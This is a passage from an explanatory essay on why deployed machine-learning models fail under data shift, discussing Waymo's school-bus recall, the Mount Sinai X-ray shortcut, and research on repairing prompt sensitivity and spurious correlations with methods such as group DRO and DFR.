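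In the recall report, Waymo describes the fault as a conflict between two goals, triggered by a changed prediction. The report does not mention training data. The inputs probably hadn't changed much, since a stopped school bus looked the same before and after the release. If the new prediction method included a retrained network, its training data might have contained too few stopped buses, but the report contains no evidence of this.

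Cars also passed school buses after the update, and human error contributed in at least one case. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car's software may have had trouble recognising the signals, which could reflect a gap in its training data, but the board had not determined the cause when it published the account in March.

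### Missing counts and real shifts

Calculating a failure rate from the twelve citations requires knowing how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. Twelve citations would be 1.2% of 1,000 encounters, but 0.012% of 100,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Citations would still undercount the failures, because the first failure Waymo identified didn't lead to a citation.

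A failure rate also needs a comparison, such as the share of human drivers who pass stopped buses on the same streets. Waymo reviewed information about human drivers before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include the figures. The Austin incident can't be used to estimate them, because investigators selected it for the Waymo car's behaviour. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if correct, that claim doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

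With both numbers, outsiders could tell how serious the fault was but not whether training data caused it. Finding the cause would require access to the training data and an experiment like the one by Zech and colleagues, who controlled the training scans. Regulators usually start with an incident and the company's explanation.

Field evidence can reveal shifts in data that testers would be unlikely to think of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments' images apart without error in the test, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A detector trained and used only at Mount Sinai could therefore have learned to treat reversed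 colours as a sign that pneumonia was less likely, and its accuracy might have dropped when the hospital replaced its machines. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed colours only when they looked through the images afterwards.

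## Attempts at repair, and what they reveal about the cause

When a deployed model fails, investigators can rarely retrain it to find the cause. Researchers who try to repair a model do retrain it, so their results are evidence of why it failed as well as how to fix it. Few repairs change only one thing, but those that do give the clearest evidence.

### Training a model to agree with itself

One treatment for prompt sensitivity is to train a model on its own most common answer. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, tried this on two models with three billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They used 11 sets of classification questions, each with 4 to 15 templates, which are different ways of wording the same question. The training has four steps:

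1. The program puts a question into every template and computes the model's probability for each answer option.
2. If more than half of the templates favour the same option, that option becomes the training label. Otherwise the program skips the question.
3. The program trains the model to give that answer in every template.
4. It also picks the templates in which the model favoured that answer most confidently, and pulls the model's probabilities in the other templates towards their average.

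The researchers measured agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer to a question. If seven of ten templates produce "yes" and three produce "no", agreement is 48/90, or 53%. They also reported F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses cases of a label or wrongly assigns it. The table shows results for the Qwen model.

| Test | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
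|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| ANLI R1 (whether a statement follows from a text) | 52.3 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 |
| StoryCloze (how a story ends) | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| CB (whether a statement follows from a text) | 46.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 66.9 | 78.5 | 47.5 | 56.5 |

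Nearly all the gain came from the majority vote. Without the fourth step, agreement rose by about as much, and F1 rose by only half a point less.

The training never used the correct answers, so it could not have supplied missing facts. On HellaSwag and StoryCloze, the model must already have been able to answer many questions correctly in most wordings, and it learned to do so in the others too. On CB and WiC, where it did badly to begin with, the majority answer was often wrong and the training made little difference. WiC is another case where the model was highly consistent but nearly useless.

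This counts against missing knowledge as the cause of much of the brittleness on these tests, but it doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. The repair added practice questions in many wordings to that data, and some of the improvement may come from practising the task.

The improvement carried over to other tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on one dataset and tested it on the other ten, agreement rose in 64 of 80 cases, and by 7.5 points on average across all 80. They did not use the three datasets with the weakest results for training, which probably raised that average. They also trained on the first five or ten templates for a dataset and tested on held-out templates. Agreement and F1 generally improved again, with one small exception. Their results for 15 templates appear to include the test templates, so they don't show whether the improvement extends to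 unseen wordings.

### More wordings, or a different way to learn from them

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, uses a harder test. It keeps the same 11 datasets for testing but trains on 48 others, so every test task is new to the model. It also scores the answers that models write, whereas Hejabi and colleagues compared the probabilities of given options. Sadrieh found that the difference between the best and worst wordings shrank when models only had to rank the options, so the agreement figures in the table may overstate how steady the model's written answers would be.

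The thesis covers four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest repair was to train on a shuffled mix of several wordings of the same examples instead of a single wording. This raised average scores by 1.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. In a separate comparison on the two smallest models, results generally became more accurate and less variable as the number of wordings grew, although each extra wording helped less than the one before. No method of choosing a single wording did as well as using many.

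This directly supports the data explanation of prompt sensitivity, since the training lacked variety in wording and adding it helped on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a model that sees each example in five wordings also trains for five times as many steps. Sadrieh did not equalise the number of steps, though early trials found no benefit from longer training.

The thesis then changes how the model learns from the same wordings. For each wording, the training program computes an adjustment to every weight. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two wordings of the same examples produced adjustments in opposite directions for 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, so opposing ones partly cancel. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest fifth of each wording's adjustments. For each weight, it then finds the direction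 with the larger total and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If three wordings produce adjustments of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5 to a weight, the ordinary average is +0.1, while Prompt-TIES uses +0.4.

On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variation in a given question's score between wordings. The examples and templates were the same, so the way the program combined them had caused part of the brittleness.

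The measure leaves out questions that a model gets wrong in every wording, because a model shouldn't get credit for failing consistently. But if training turns a question that the model sometimes gets right into one it always gets wrong, that question drops out and the model looks steadier. In a small sample of difficult questions, a Prompt-TIES model got one wrong in every wording. This problem is a concern for the Llama model, which was less accurate with Prompt-TIES than with the best alternatives. It is less of a concern for the Qwen model, where Prompt-TIES improved both accuracy and steadiness.

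The advantage disappeared on the two models with eight billion parameters. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights, and suggests that merging adjustments weight by weight doesn't suit LoRA. The larger models differed in both size and training technique, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

The thesis also tested PPCL, an earlier method that penalises a model when its probabilities differ between wordings of the same example. On the Llama models, PPCL made the probabilities more alike for wordings used in training, but not on new tasks and wordings. PPCL was the best method on the larger Llama model, but worse than training on a single wording on both Qwen models. A consistency penalty can therefore teach a model to treat particular wordings alike without teaching it what makes two wordings equivalent.

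Even after all these repairs, the difference in score between the best and worst prompt wordings was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model. Neither study trained models to cope with typing errors, which lowered every model's score in *Brittlebench*.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Researchers have been trying for longer to stop models from relying on shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used three tasks. The first was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually indicated the answer. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The second was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. In the third, a language model had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never"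 were a misleading clue.

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and minimised

the largest, over all groups, of the average penalty within the group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the penalty on its worst group. Suppose one rule has a penalty of 0.1 on 95% of the pictures and 2.0 on the rest, while another has a penalty of 0.3 on all of them. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, so it results in the first rule, whose average is about 0.2. Group DRO results in the second, because its worst group has a penalty of only 0.3.

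| Task and length of training | Worst group: ordinary | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ordinary | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, full | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Birds, stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour, full | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Hair colour, stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Sentence pairs, full | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
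| Sentence pairs, stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With full training, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three tasks. The networks had fitted practically every training example, including the exceptions, so even the worst group's penalty was close to zero and group DRO had nothing left to correct. But a network can memorise 56 unusual pictures without learning to recognise a waterbird on land. Stopping training early prevented this memorising, and group DRO then made a large difference. Both changes were needed, because stopping early without group DRO greatly lowered the worst group's accuracy for birds and hair colour.

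The photographs and their labels stayed the same, and they evidently contained enough information for a much better rule, so the spurious correlation in the data was only part of the cause. However, Group DRO does need extra information in the form of a group label for every training example, which someone has to provide.

Changing the data also works. In a method called DFR, researchers retrain only the final layer of a trained network, using a small set in which the groups are balanced. *SAGE* (2026), which compares its own method with older ones, reports that DFR raised the worst group's accuracy on the bird pictures from 73.2% to 92.9%, slightly above the 89.9% for group DRO. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, it must already have been extracting the features needed to recognise the birds, but the final layer was relying too heavily on the background. Murray and colleagues'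 balancing experiment on false inventions repaired a language model in a similar way.

Both repairs are harder to apply when the exceptions are very rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared group DRO, DFR and newer methods on small, heavily skewed image collections. The images set aside for choosing settings, such as when to stop training, were skewed too. If they include only three waterbirds on land, one mistake changes the worst group's accuracy by 33 percentage points, so the choice of settings is largely luck. The study also found that software for discovering the groups automatically worked poorly under these conditions.

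A method that Bender had helped develop was the most consistently effective in their tests. It generates altered versions of the training pictures to break the link between the label and the misleading feature, so it too repairs the data.

Most of these methods also require someone to notice the spurious correlation first. At Mount Sinai, for example, nobody could have defined the right groups until Zech and colleagues noticed the reversed colours.

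### When the right examples are absent

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups. If the average penalty is at most 0.3 in every group, it is at most 0.3 in any mixture of them. This bound does not cover groups that were absent from training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested that harder case on seven image collections, each containing several sources or styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Within each collection, they trained on all but one source or style and tested on the one left out. Over 45,900 training runs, they compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including group DRO, and gave all nine the same networks and the same effort in choosing settings.

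Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, group DRO 65.5% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also outperformed previously published results for specialised methods. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and altered copies of the training pictures. Some of the earlier progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a poorly tuned baseline.

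The result was more complicated for a collection of coloured digits in which the relationship between colour and label differs between sources. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work the same way in every source, scored 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training. When the researchers chose settings by looking at results on the test source, it scored 70.2% against 58.5%. So the training data and the new objective could produce a better rule, but the researchers could not tell from scores on the training sources which settings produced it. This is another example of underspecification, at the stage where a developer chooses between finished networks.

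Architecture can matter as much as these objectives. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary training averaged 59.8% on four such collections with ResNet-50 and 61.9% with DeiT-S/16, a newer design. The specialised method SAGM also reached 61.9% with ResNet-50. But DeiT did worse on TerraInc, one of the four collections, scoring 42.0% compared with 47.2% for ResNet-50.

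### Training on the missing source

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the question to video, sound, text and machine vibrations. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training. They also trained networks directly on data from the test source to estimate the best achievable accuracy. Each row of the table gives the highest score among the eight specialised methods, which makes them look better than they are because the winner is picked after the results are known.

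| Task and test source | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, average of four operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Motor faults, hardest condition | 42.3% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| Actions by cartoon figures, after training on people and animals | 53.4% | 55.8% | 88.5% |
| Actions in three kitchens, average | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
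| Actions in the first kitchen | 57.5% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Sentiment in video clips, average | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

(The rows on actions use video and sound.)

"Marginal" fairly describes the result for sentiment, but the best method for motor faults gained more than eight points. A better objection is that no method was reliably good. The method that came first on kitchen actions came last on motor faults, below ordinary training, so a developer facing a new task has no safe choice.

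The last column is the best evidence here for the data explanation. On the hardest motor condition, the right training data raised accuracy by 57 points, while the best change of method raised it by nine. The network lacked examples from that condition and had no general difficulty with motor faults. Because the test recordings came from the same source as the added examples, those examples may have taught it a better rule or only new shortcuts that work in that condition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the practical point that anyone who wants to classify cartoons would do best to collect a few labelled cartoons.

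A network trained on other kitchens got 57.5% of actions right in the first kitchen, but a network trained on that very kitchen got only 60.2%. Most of the first network's errors therefore had little to do with the change of kitchen, although a reader who saw only its score would have blamed the change.
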